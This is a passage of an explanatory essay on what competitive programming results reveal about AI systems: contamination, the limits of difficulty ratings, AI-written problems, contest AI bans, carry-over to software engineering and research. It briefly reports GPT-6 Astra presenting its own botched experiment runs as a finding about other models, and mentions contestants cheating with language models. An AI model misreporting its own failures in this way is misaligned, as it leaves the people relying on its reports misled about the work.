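The reply to the recall argument is that human champions also train on past problems. Someone who practised five problems a day for twelve years would solve about 22,000, and nobody would call their victories mere recall. Contestants are expected to know the standard techniques, and contests partly test whether they can recognise which one fits.

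Nvidia's experiments support this reply. Ficek and colleagues removed the test problems from the training set, along with any duplicates they found. After they trained their smaller model on worked solutions to the remaining problems, its score on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 17.6% to 70.7%, and its single-program score on the 2025 IOI rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Some near copies may have remained, but they are unlikely to explain gains this large. The model had evidently learned methods it could apply to other problems.

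The model trained on 1.2 million worked solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. There were about 55 solutions per problem on average, and the model went through the whole collection three times. When the team skipped these solutions and had the model learn only from its own attempts, 30 training steps raised its IOI score by just three points, to 24.9%. Human champions learn from far fewer examples, which is one reason people take contest success as a sign of a quick learner, but a model's success on the same problems doesn't support that conclusion.

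Having read a solution is also often not enough for a model to solve a problem. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CodeContests problems from before their training cut-offs, and both still did badly on some kinds of hard problems. The models may, however, have remembered the answers to some of the problems they solved.

### What a live win on new problems adds

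At AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final, OpenAI's system worked offline on newly written problems, so it almost certainly had no exact copies to draw on. A near copy of Problem E is also unlikely, because the twelve finalists know the archives extremely well and none of them solved it. The system also needed hours and several failed attempts for the hardest problems, which doesn't look like recalling a stored solution.

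Still, a model's training data may include far more than any finalist has read, including obscure regional contests and mathematical papers in many languages. An idea that was new to everyone at the contest could have appeared there. Researchers could check by searching the data for the key idea behind each solution, but only OpenAI has access to the data, and searching for ideas is much less reliable than searching for text.

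## Can a contest measure a system stronger than its problem setters?

None of the twelve finalists solved Problem E at AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final, but the problem's author, maroonrk, must have had a working solution before the contest began. Algorithm contests can't normally include a problem that their own setters can't solve, even if it is too hard for every contestant. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, so the final couldn't show how much harder a problem would have to be for the system to fail.

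### How setters create problems

In 2019 the Codeforces setter antontrygubO_o asked four well-known problem setters how they work. Some start with a question and try to answer it. For example, rng_58, who ran AtCoder's contests at the time, wondered on a train what share of the seats fill up before people start sitting next to each other. His experiments gave 1/2 − 1/(2e²), or about 43%. He found the question hard to describe precisely, but eventually thought of an elementary version and made it a contest problem.

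Other setters start with a solution, such as a new way to use a known algorithm, and look for a problem that requires it. Setters also commonly change an existing problem. All eight expert setters interviewed for *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) said they often build on a specific earlier problem by adding, removing or changing conditions.

Three of the four setters said that starting with a question tends to produce better problems. But antontrygubO_o points out that working backward from the key idea allows weaker competitors to write difficult ones. They don't have to find the idea, so they can write a problem that they couldn't have solved from the statement alone. Um_nik, one of the four, warns that an inexperienced setter may become attached to the original solution and miss an easier one.

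Setters also have far more time than contestants. *Some reflections as a round setter* (RobinFromTheHood, 2024) describes taking six months to get from the first idea to a finished Division 3 round. At the IOI, a committee reviews and reworks each proposed task, sometimes radically. *Invisible Contributors* (Schrijvers, 2026) identified 135 people who had written IOI tasks and found that 66 had competed at the IOI. Half of those 66 wrote their first task five or more years after their last olympiad.

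Time explains part of the gap between setters and contestants. The Codeforces user galen_colin needed six to eight hours to solve a problem that nobody had solved during its round. Contestants had only a few hours for that problem and seven others.

Even with months to work, a setter needs a reference solution that handles every valid input, which limits what the contest can measure. If a system finds a much better algorithm than the setter's, the judge returns the same "accepted" verdict as for an ordinary solution, so the scoreboard doesn't show the difference.

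### What full marks can't show

Suppose one system solves 90% of problems as hard as those in the AtCoder final, and another solves 99%. If success on each problem is independent, the weaker system gets full marks in a five-problem contest 59% of the time and the stronger one 95% of the time. Both get full marks in 56% of contests, so their scores are the same even though the weaker system fails ten times as often.

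More problems would distinguish these two systems. A perfect score on five problems, like five straight wins, is compatible with a success rate as low as 55%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 100% on the 18 olympiad problems, which is compatible with a rate as low as 85%. But good problems are scarce. In the 2019 interviews, rng_58 said most contest sites had trouble finding enough of them.

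If two systems can solve everything that human setters can write, no number of those problems will separate them. Setters can only try to write harder ones, and AtCoder's finals have moved toward harder problems. *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025) lists five tasks worth 6,600 points in total, the hardest worth 2,000, with five hours to solve them. The next year's finals, under the same writer, were worth 8,300 points and lasted seven hours.

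Harder problems make a contest less informative about people. No finalist solved C or E in 2026, so those two problems, worth 4,000 points, did not help rank the humans. A contest hard enough to separate the best AI systems might leave most of the finalists with zero points.

### The top of the difficulty scale

Codeforces difficulty ratings have a similar limit, because they come from human results. If everyone fails a problem, the results show that it is hard but not how hard.

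Suppose ten contestants rated 3500 all fail to solve a problem. If the problem's true difficulty were 3500, all ten would fail only 0.1% of the time. At 4000 the probability is 58%, and at 5000 it is 99.8%. The probability keeps rising with difficulty, so no finite rating fits best, just as none does for a system that wins every contest.

Codeforces caps problem difficulty at 3500, so a label of 3500 means "3500 or more". A contestant rated 3600 has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose true difficulty is 3600, but only a 1% chance of solving one whose true difficulty is 4400. Both problems would be labeled 3500, and the rating formula would predict a 64% chance of solving each. If a system solves half of a set of problems whose true difficulty is 4000, a rating based on their labels will be 3500, which is 500 points too low.

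In 2024, a commenter on galen_colin's post suggested raising the cap to 3700, because the typical performance of second-placed contestants had risen by about 200 points since Codeforces introduced the cap. This would help a little, but there would still be no human results far above the new cap.

The site sometimes gives unsolved problems ratings that are far too low. The problem that took galen_colin six to eight hours was listed at 2000, and another that nobody had officially solved was listed at 1900. galen_colin suspects the cause was one user, rainboy, who has a fairly low rating but starts each contest with the hardest problem and often solves it. With so few solvers, one unusual person can move a problem's rating by more than 1,000 points. These are probably the two misrated problems that OpenAI's o3 failed in its Codeforces evaluation, since the ratings and dates match.

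AI use by contestants now distorts the scale too. In Codeforces Global Round 29, in autumn 2025, more people solved Problem G, worth 4,500 points, than Problem F, worth 3,000. Um_nik, who coordinated the round, blamed cheaters using language models. He warned that the number of solvers may now reflect a problem's difficulty for models more than its difficulty for people. Many honest contestants saw the count, assumed G was easy and skipped F.

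Evaluators could extend the scale by using AI systems' results to rate problems, much as chess engines get their ratings by playing each other. If a system rated 3800 solves a problem half the time, the problem's difficulty is about 3800, even if no person can solve it. Evaluators could then use such problems to rate a stronger system. Each step would take the scale further from human results, though, and a rating of 4500 would mostly describe how one AI system compares with another.

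### Ranking by speed or attempts

If two systems both get full marks, the existing rules can still rank them. AtCoder's final breaks ties by finishing time plus five minutes for each wrong attempt, so a system that finishes in 300 minutes with ten wrong attempts (350 minutes in total) ranks below one that finishes in 340 minutes with one wrong attempt (345 minutes).

Time is a poor measure of ability because a developer can often reduce it by running more processors. The comparison also depends on which resource the evaluator counts. On the 18 olympiad problems, Gemini 4 Argon did better than GPT-6 Astra on time and cost but worse on tokens. Such figures can help someone choose a model, but they don't show which one could solve a harder problem.

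Counting attempts also has a ceiling, since no system can do better than a correct first submission. OpenAI's system already achieved this on most problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. A system can also make fewer wrong submissions by testing its programs more before submitting them, so the count depends partly on how much time and computing power it uses.

Organisers could instead shorten the contest. After two hours of the 2026 final, OpenAI's system still hadn't solved problems D or E, so a two-hour version could have separated it from a faster system. But the contest would then measure only how quickly systems solve problems that the setter can also solve.

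### Problems the setter hasn't solved

Heuristic contests avoid most of this difficulty, because the setter needs a way to score answers but doesn't have to know the best one. AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata tries the problems beforehand. According to Sakana AI, his scores are sometimes higher than the eventual winner's. The contest works just as well when a contestant beats him, because a better answer still gets a higher score.

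Each test still has a best possible answer, even if nobody knows it. As programs approach it, their scores get closer together, and small differences may depend on which random inputs the organisers generated. A heuristic contest can therefore rank systems that are much stronger than its setters, but a small lead near the best possible score is hard to interpret.

Some problems with exact answers also need no reference solution, because a checker can confirm an answer directly. One Codeforces problem that Zhou and colleagues use as an example asks for two perpendicular line segments inside a rectangle. Their endpoints must have whole-number coordinates, and each segment must have at least a given length. For a 4 × 4 square and a minimum length of 5, the two diagonals are a valid answer. The checker only has to confirm that the endpoints lie inside the square, that each length, √32 or about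 5.66, is at least 5, and that the directions (4, 4) and (4, −4) are perpendicular:

4 × 4 + 4 × (−4) = 0

If the minimum length is 6, no answer exists, because even the diagonals are too short. A program that prints "impossible" would be right, but this checker couldn't confirm it. The setter must therefore know that an answer exists, and can ensure this by hiding one in the input. For example, a setter could choose two groups of 50 large numbers with the same total, shuffle them together, and ask for a split into two groups of equal sum. There are about 6 × 10^29 ways to split 100 numbers into two groups, but checking a proposed split takes 98 additions.

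The setter in this example knows one answer but has no general method for finding it, so can't judge whether the time limit is reasonable. If every system fails, the problem may have been too hard for all of them or practically impossible. If one succeeds, it may have found a weakness in how the setter hid the answer. The method also excludes many ordinary contest problems, such as the pair-counting exercise, where a checker can't verify that 19,999,900,000 is the right count without doing the counting itself.

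For those problems, a setter without a fast solution could compare each program's output with that of a brute-force solution, but this misses errors that appear only on large inputs. Setters could also use open research problems whose answers are easy to check, but the setters would not know whether anyone could solve them.

### Problems written by AI

If human setters are the limit, an AI system could write the problems instead. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a procedure modeled on how people write problems. They gave a language model a random Codeforces problem rated below 2200 and asked it to create a new one by changing the conditions. The model also had to write a fast reference solution and a brute-force program. The system kept a problem only if the two programs gave consistent answers on a large set of tests, excluding those where the brute-force program timed out. This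 check removed 27% of the error-prone problems and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%.

Top human competitors then graded the problems. They considered 3.2% good enough for a contest at the level of the ICPC or IOI and found some novelty or creativity in 23%. Most were usable as training data, although the paper gives two figures, 61.6% and "over 80%".

The model mostly combined known techniques, and its problems tended to require specific knowledge or complicated code. They depended less often on a clever observation, which rng_58 values most in a problem. He regards competitive programming as a contest in solving mathematical puzzles and ranks knowledge of advanced algorithms last among the skills it should test.

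The new problems were also not hard enough to test the best systems. On average, they were 334 rating points harder than the originals, and the novel ones were 498 points harder. The originals were rated below 2200, so even the novel problems had an average difficulty below about 2700, while several AI systems had ratings above 3000 by 2026.

About 4.2% of the problems were solvable, but not by the model that wrote them. In one of these, two rival restaurant chains choose sites in a road network shaped like a tree. Neighbouring sites can't belong to different chains, and sites two steps apart can't belong to the same one. The model had changed the rules of an existing problem, and the old method no longer worked. Changing a rule takes much less skill than finding the new solution, so an AI can set problems that it can't solve.

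But the automatic check discards such problems because the model's reference solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues needed human experts to recognise that the problems were valid. A contest with an AI setter is therefore still limited by what the setter can solve, unless someone stronger is available to solve the problems.

Human experts may also have to judge the quality of problems. The experts' judgments of quality had a correlation of 0.71 with one another, and those of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.72. But the correlation between o3 and the experts was only 0.07. A contest selected by those models could have included many problems that experienced setters would reject.

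More recent work has used AI-written problems mainly for training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, describes problems based on ideas from computer science papers or on a list of 1,000 algorithms. To make harder problems, the developers had a model combine the ideas of two problems into a third. They ran the solutions and tests against each other to remove errors, but this check cannot detect whether a problem is dull. It is unclear how experts would rate problems written by the strongest models of late 2026, which are far better at solving problems than the models of 2025.

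Two rival systems could also set problems for each other, each scoring a point when the other fails. This would keep working however strong they became. The rules would have to require a reference program that solves every valid input, because otherwise a system could win by hiding answers, as in the example with the two groups of numbers. Even then, the result would partly measure skill at setting problems, and the two systems might find different topics difficult.

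### How organisers have responded

Contest organisers have mostly tried to protect competition between people. Some Codeforces setters at first avoided problems that AI could solve. In the comments under a post by DNR from early 2025, a tester reports that authors rejected many good problems for this reason, and one author admits to rejecting "countless" problems. That author stopped after OpenAI released o3-mini, because the practice took too much time and sacrificed too much quality. DNR argued that problems written to defeat AI were often unnatural and that setters should write problems for people to enjoy, whether or not AI could solve them.

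AtCoder's hardest regular series, the Grand Contest, allowed AI until September 2025, on the assumption that its setters would avoid problems that AI could solve alone. Then AI solved Problem C of Grand Contest 073, worth 1,400 points. maroonrk (2025), who wrote the problem and runs the series, apologised to the contestants. He had tested his problems on GPT-5 Pro until he reached its usage limit, and it hadn't solved this one, although he had tried the final wording only twice. He had believed he could choose good problems that AI couldn't solve, but concluded that he "didn't have the ability to identify such problems."

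He kept the contest rated because nobody had broken a rule, and he banned AI from later Grand Contests. AtCoder had already done the same one level down, in the harder division of its Regional Contest. According to AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*, that division lost its exemption from the AI ban because AI could solve many of its easier problems.

Codeforces also bans AI, but Um_nik wrote in autumn 2025 that the site's rules for coordinators and authors contained nothing about making problems resistant to language models, and he doubted this would ever change. A coordinator commented that he had never rejected a problem for being solvable by AI and wouldn't know which problems AI couldn't solve.

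It is unclear whether the IOI or the ICPC has changed how it sets problems. They have less reason to, because their finalists compete in a supervised hall and can't easily consult a model.

AtCoder gave two reasons for its 2026 ban on AI in short heuristic contests. AI could now do much of the thinking and experimenting that made the contests interesting, and people who paid for more expensive AI plans had an advantage. But the company doesn't want to keep tightening the rules as models improve. Once AI is cheap enough, AtCoder may offer contestants an official AI service with a fixed credit limit and allow no other.

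The planned "with AI" division for long contests won't be a test of AI systems either. AtCoder's survey about the new divisions, *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート*, proposes rules that allow generally available AI services but exclude tools built specifically for these contests, such as ALE-Agent. AtCoder wants people to solve the problems and doesn't want the division to become a contest in AI development.

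## Does contest skill carry over to software engineering?

AI models that got better at contests have mostly got better at software engineering too, but a lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the other. GPT-6 Astra, for example, earned full marks on 18 olympiad problems, but in a test with real freelance projects, evaluators judged its work at least as good as a professional's only about a fifth of the time. Many of those projects involved little programming, but contests also cover only part of the programming that engineers do.

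### What a contest leaves out

In the pair-counting exercise, the problem statement gives the list, the target and the limits. At a company, the same task might start with a manager asking for a way to help customers use up their gift vouchers. The programmer first has to find out whether the delivery fee counts towards the total, and whether a customer can buy two of the same item if only one is in stock. In a contest, the problem setter has answered all such questions before the contest starts.

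She then has to fit her change into the shop's existing software, whereas a contestant starts with an empty file. The shop's software may run to hundreds of thousands of lines that other people wrote. Prices may come from one part and discounts from another, and a change that finds the right pairs could still break the checkout page.

The shop's website also has to be secure, because a stranger may send it malformed requests in the hope of seeing other customers' vouchers, whereas contest input always obeys the stated limits. Next year the shop may want to suggest sets of three items, and somebody would then have to read and change her code. Contestants can leave their code untidy because they rarely need it again after the contest.

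The shop may not need the feature. If customers could keep the unspent balance on a voucher, nobody would have to search for pairs. Noticing this could save more work than any algorithm, but contestants earn no points for deciding that a problem isn't worth solving.

### Scores that rose together

OpenAI tested whether its models' progress in contests extended to engineering. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports results on two engineering benchmarks as well as Codeforces ratings. One of these benchmarks, HackerRank Astra, has 65 tasks modelled on real project work, such as adding features to a web application. The code is spread over several files, and the model gets no sample tests.

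SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users or developers reported in open-source software. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model receives the problem report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that check that whatever worked before still works.

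| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified, gain over the model above | Astra, solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – | 50.9% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 8.1 points | 60.9% |
| o1 | 1673 | 8.6 points | 63.9% |
| o3 | 2724 | 22.8 points | Not reported |

SWE-bench Verified scores rose by about two percentage points for every 100 points of Codeforces rating at each step from one model to the next (1.8, 2.1 and 2.2). Astra scores rose less steadily, by 2.2 points per 100 rating points from GPT-4o to o1-preview but only 0.7 from o1-preview to o1.

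These four models all come from one company and may not have been tested under identical conditions. OpenAI hadn't trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so it worked through Agentless, a ready-made procedure for finding and changing the relevant code. It isn't clear whether o3 worked the same way, so better tools could explain part of its gain.

### Why the two could rise together

Practice on contest problems might make a model a better engineer. During reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to OpenAI, this taught its models to break a complex task into parts, notice their own mistakes and try another approach when the first one failed. A programmer looking for a bug in an unfamiliar codebase needs the same habits.

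Alternatively, both scores could rise for a common reason. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, and developers can train one model on both contest problems and engineering tasks. Both scores would then rise even if contest practice did not improve engineering skill.

OpenAI's 2024 olympiad entry, o1-ioi, could have helped to separate these explanations. Extra training on contest-style problems had lifted its rating 134 points above o1's. A higher score than o1's on SWE-bench Verified would have been good evidence that contest practice carries over, but the paper gives no engineering scores for o1-ioi.

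A correlation across dozens of models wouldn't settle whether contest skill carries over either. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so contest scores would probably also correlate with scores in translation or geography. Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative, and their order can differ between contests and software engineering. On the Vals AI olympiad benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.8%. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, has a version for software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Fable leads on that version by 167 to 164, although Astra set a record of 170 on the version for mathematics.

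A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked models on 206 difficult tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. Astra came first overall with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but they call Astra "bad at SWE" (software engineering) in their headline.

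### Do good contestants make good engineers?

People have long asked the same question about human programmers. Arpa, a Codeforces user, quotes Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, as saying in a talk that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". Norvig suggested that winners were used to producing solutions fast and moving on, while people who went slowly and made sure things were right did better on the job.

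In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, explains where the remark came from. In the mid-2000s, a team at Google trained a machine-learning model to predict employees' performance from facts about them. The model gave each fact a positive or negative weight, and the weight for taking part in programming contests was negative.

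The way a company hires can produce a negative weight even if contest skill is useful. Furrow compares Google with a basketball team that relies on scouts for half its players and recruits the rest from a list of the country's highest jumpers. The jumpers will be the worst players on the team because it accepted them with less evidence that they could play. Furrow believes Google similarly relied too much on contests when hiring. It took him on as an intern after a single phone interview, when he had a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience.

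*Berkson's paradox* (2015) illustrates a related effect with a university that gives each applicant a contest score and a job score, both from 0 to 100, and admits everyone whose total is at least 150. Suppose the two scores are unrelated and every value is equally likely. An applicant with a contest score of 60 needs a job score of at least 90, while one with a contest score of 100 needs at least 50.

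| Contest score | Job scores among those admitted | Average job score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 to 100 | 95 |
| 80 | 70 to 100 | 85 |
| 100 | 50 to 100 | 75 |

The correlation between contest success and performance at work is zero among all applicants but −0.5 among those admitted. Anyone who studied only the admitted students would conclude that contest winners do worse at work.

Selection can even reverse a positive relationship. Suppose both scores follow bell curves with the same spread and have a correlation of ρ among all applicants, and a company hires the tenth with the highest totals. The correlation among those hired is then

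((1 + ρ)k − (1 − ρ)) / ((1 + ρ)k + (1 − ρ))

where k, about 0.17, is the share of the variance in total scores that remains after the selection. With ρ = 0.5, the result is about −0.33. To get a correlation of zero among those hired, ρ would have to be about 0.71. A real company can't see job performance before it hires someone, so the effect would be weaker in practice.

Google's rule was to hire only candidates better than its average employee (Norvig 2006, *Hiring*). If recruiters let a contest win make up for weaknesses elsewhere, we would expect some distortion of this kind. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) points out that the remark was never plausible for people in general, because most people can't program at all.

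Furrow's other objections concern the model itself. It gave the winner of the TopCoder Open, a major contest, the same label as someone who had lost an easy ICPC regional, so it couldn't measure the effect of doing well. Its weights are also hard to interpret individually. Furrow describes an advertising model in which the chance of a click seemed to fall by 10% when the user and the advertiser were both in Germany. This could happen if another fact, such as a German word in the advertisement, had already raised the chance by 20%, so that German users who saw German advertisements were still more likely to click.

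Experience may have played a part too. In a discussion on I_love_Hoang_Yen's Codeforces blog, a Google engineer writes that people hired from contests were typically fresh graduates or had only a few years' experience. An employee in a first job may perform worse than an older colleague for reasons unrelated to contests.

Norvig later withdrew the claim. The correlation had appeared in a small early data set and disappeared once Google gathered more data. That leaves little evidence that contest success harms an engineer's work. There is also little evidence of how much it helps, since a weak correlation among Google's employees is compatible with a strong one among all programmers.

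Selection can also mislead people who compare AI models. Most comparisons cover only a few of the best models, and a model can get into that group by being exceptional at either contests or engineering. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could therefore rank in opposite orders on the two skills even if the skills were closely correlated across all models. That overall correlation wouldn't help a company choose between the two models for engineering work, and their engineering results would be a better guide.

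### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

SWE-bench Verified is closer to engineering than Codeforces is, but success still means passing tests. On a real project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it. To compare the two standards, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026).

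The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch, and they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so their judgements were partly subjective. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, and the tests missed this. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

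OpenAI credited GPT-5 with eleven of the twelve solved problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, but METR found the model's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models in the study. Contest judging would not have revealed this weakness because it doesn't assess how code is written.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the stylistic faults. The study provides little evidence about large changes, because the human versions of the patches changed only about 17 lines on average. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since replaced.

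It is unclear whether the gap was widening. The benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores. When METR counted only models that had been the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that also works. But when METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues, they would have accepted a patch for only one. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks are wrong, ambiguous or impossible. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that by February 2026 OpenAI had stopped regarding the benchmark as a useful measure of the best models because of faulty tests and contamination.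 For newer models, OpenAI could therefore no longer use the benchmark to support its case for carry-over, as it once had.

### Whole jobs

Epoch AI graded six models by the standards it applies to its own staff (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It gave each model 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, building an interactive data tool or planning a research project. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, one attempt and no human help.

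Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work by the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That share of the points would have been enough for a gold medal at the 2026 IOI, but Epoch would have sent every one of these pieces of work back for revision. If a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time.

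The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow, but it included so much information that the result was hard to read. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about those models. In both cases, the main difficulty was noticing a problem that no test would detect.

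The researchers also had to remove one task, making a simple chart to Epoch's standard. Fable 5.1 could usually do this in one try, and the group now partly automates this step in its daily work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmarks. Models with nearly the same benchmark results can therefore differ considerably at work. But the set of tasks was small and came from one employer, and most of the tasks weren't software engineering.

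The Remote Labor Index is a broader test that gives AI agents real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, the month after OpenAI's system solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals. In a comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, a reader gives GPT-5's score as 1.7%. Among the failures, 45.6% fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

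Scores have since risen fast. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the increase came from the testers' improvements to the software that lets models act as agents. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Much of the index tests skills that a human programmer may also lack. A champion programmer who had never used architectural software would do badly on an architecture project, but this wouldn't mean they were bad at coding. The index is good evidence against treating contest results as a measure of professional work in general, but weaker evidence about software engineering, which is only part of what it tests.

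### Do better models save engineers time?

Even an AI-generated patch that a maintainer would accept is useful only if producing it takes less effort than writing it by hand. In early 2025, METR measured how AI affected the time 16 experienced developers spent on tasks in their own open-source projects. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Willison reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

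METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, but it didn't produce a reliable answer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most reluctant to give it up, so results from the remaining participants understate how useful it is.

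For example, suppose half of 100 developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save nothing. The true average saving is 20%. If 40 of those who save time refuse to take part, the average among the remaining 60 is under 7%. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore out of date, but this experiment couldn't show how large the benefit had become.

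METR's latest study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so no one had to give up AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, which resembled a heuristic contest because participants could measure after every change whether the script had become faster.

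Ordinary engineering work seems to have benefited less from the same model. *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-written article, summarises a study by Yining Hua of Harvard. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 almost overnight on 12 June 2026, and developers who had relied on it had to use an older model, mostly Opus 4.8, until 1 July. The rate at which projects merged their work barely changed. Five upgrades to newer models in 2026 also brought no reliable increase. Adopting a coding agent made a much larger difference than upgrading the model.

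These two results don't contradict each other. The replacement in June was a newer model than the one in METR's pilot, and two and a half weeks may be too short for an effect to appear. Writing code is also only one step in releasing software. If it takes up a third of the total time and becomes 1.8 times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (2/3 + (1/3)/1.8) ≈ 1.17

or 17%. Even if writing code took no time at all, the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast.

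The other steps can also get slower. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

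## Does contest skill indicate research ability?

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which computer scientists had built a large body of work. This is far harder than solving any contest problem. Yet two months earlier, in a test where models had to pick which of two research proposals experts preferred, the best model was right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that do well in contests have also become good at solving precisely stated open problems, but contest skill is a much poorer guide to whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

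### What a contest problem gives away

In the pair-counting exercise, the contestant knows from the start that a fast solution exists, because the setter has written one. The contestant can also infer something about its form from the limits, which rule out comparing all the pairs. The finished program is perhaps twenty lines long, and the judge grades it within seconds.

A researcher may spend years looking for something that doesn't exist, a mistake a contestant can hardly make because the problem statement specifies what to produce. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the conjecture. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had probably made little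 progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

Famous conjectures still spare a researcher some of the work, because someone else has picked the question.

| | Contest problem | Open conjecture | New line of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who states the question | The setter | Earlier researchers | The researcher |
| Is a solution known to exist? | Yes | No, and the statement may be false | No, and the question may be a bad one |
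| Who judges the answer | A computer, within seconds | Experts, or a computer if the proof is formal | Other researchers, often over years |

### The 3-SAT result

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A formula contains n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions (clauses) with three parts each, such as "a or b or not c". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Exhaustive search tries all 2^n choices, which for 100 variables is about 10^30. People had found faster methods, but each extra variable still multiplied their proven worst-case running time by a fixed factor.

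The hypothesis was that no method can escape this. In symbols, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some inputs. Researchers used it as a starting point for showing that many other problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for a formula with m clauses as

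(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The first factor grows slowly by comparison. In the second, the exponent per variable is log log n / √log n, up to a constant factor. With base-2 logarithms, this is 1 for 65,536 variables, 0.66 for 2^100 variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000. It eventually falls below any positive c, so the hypothesis is false.

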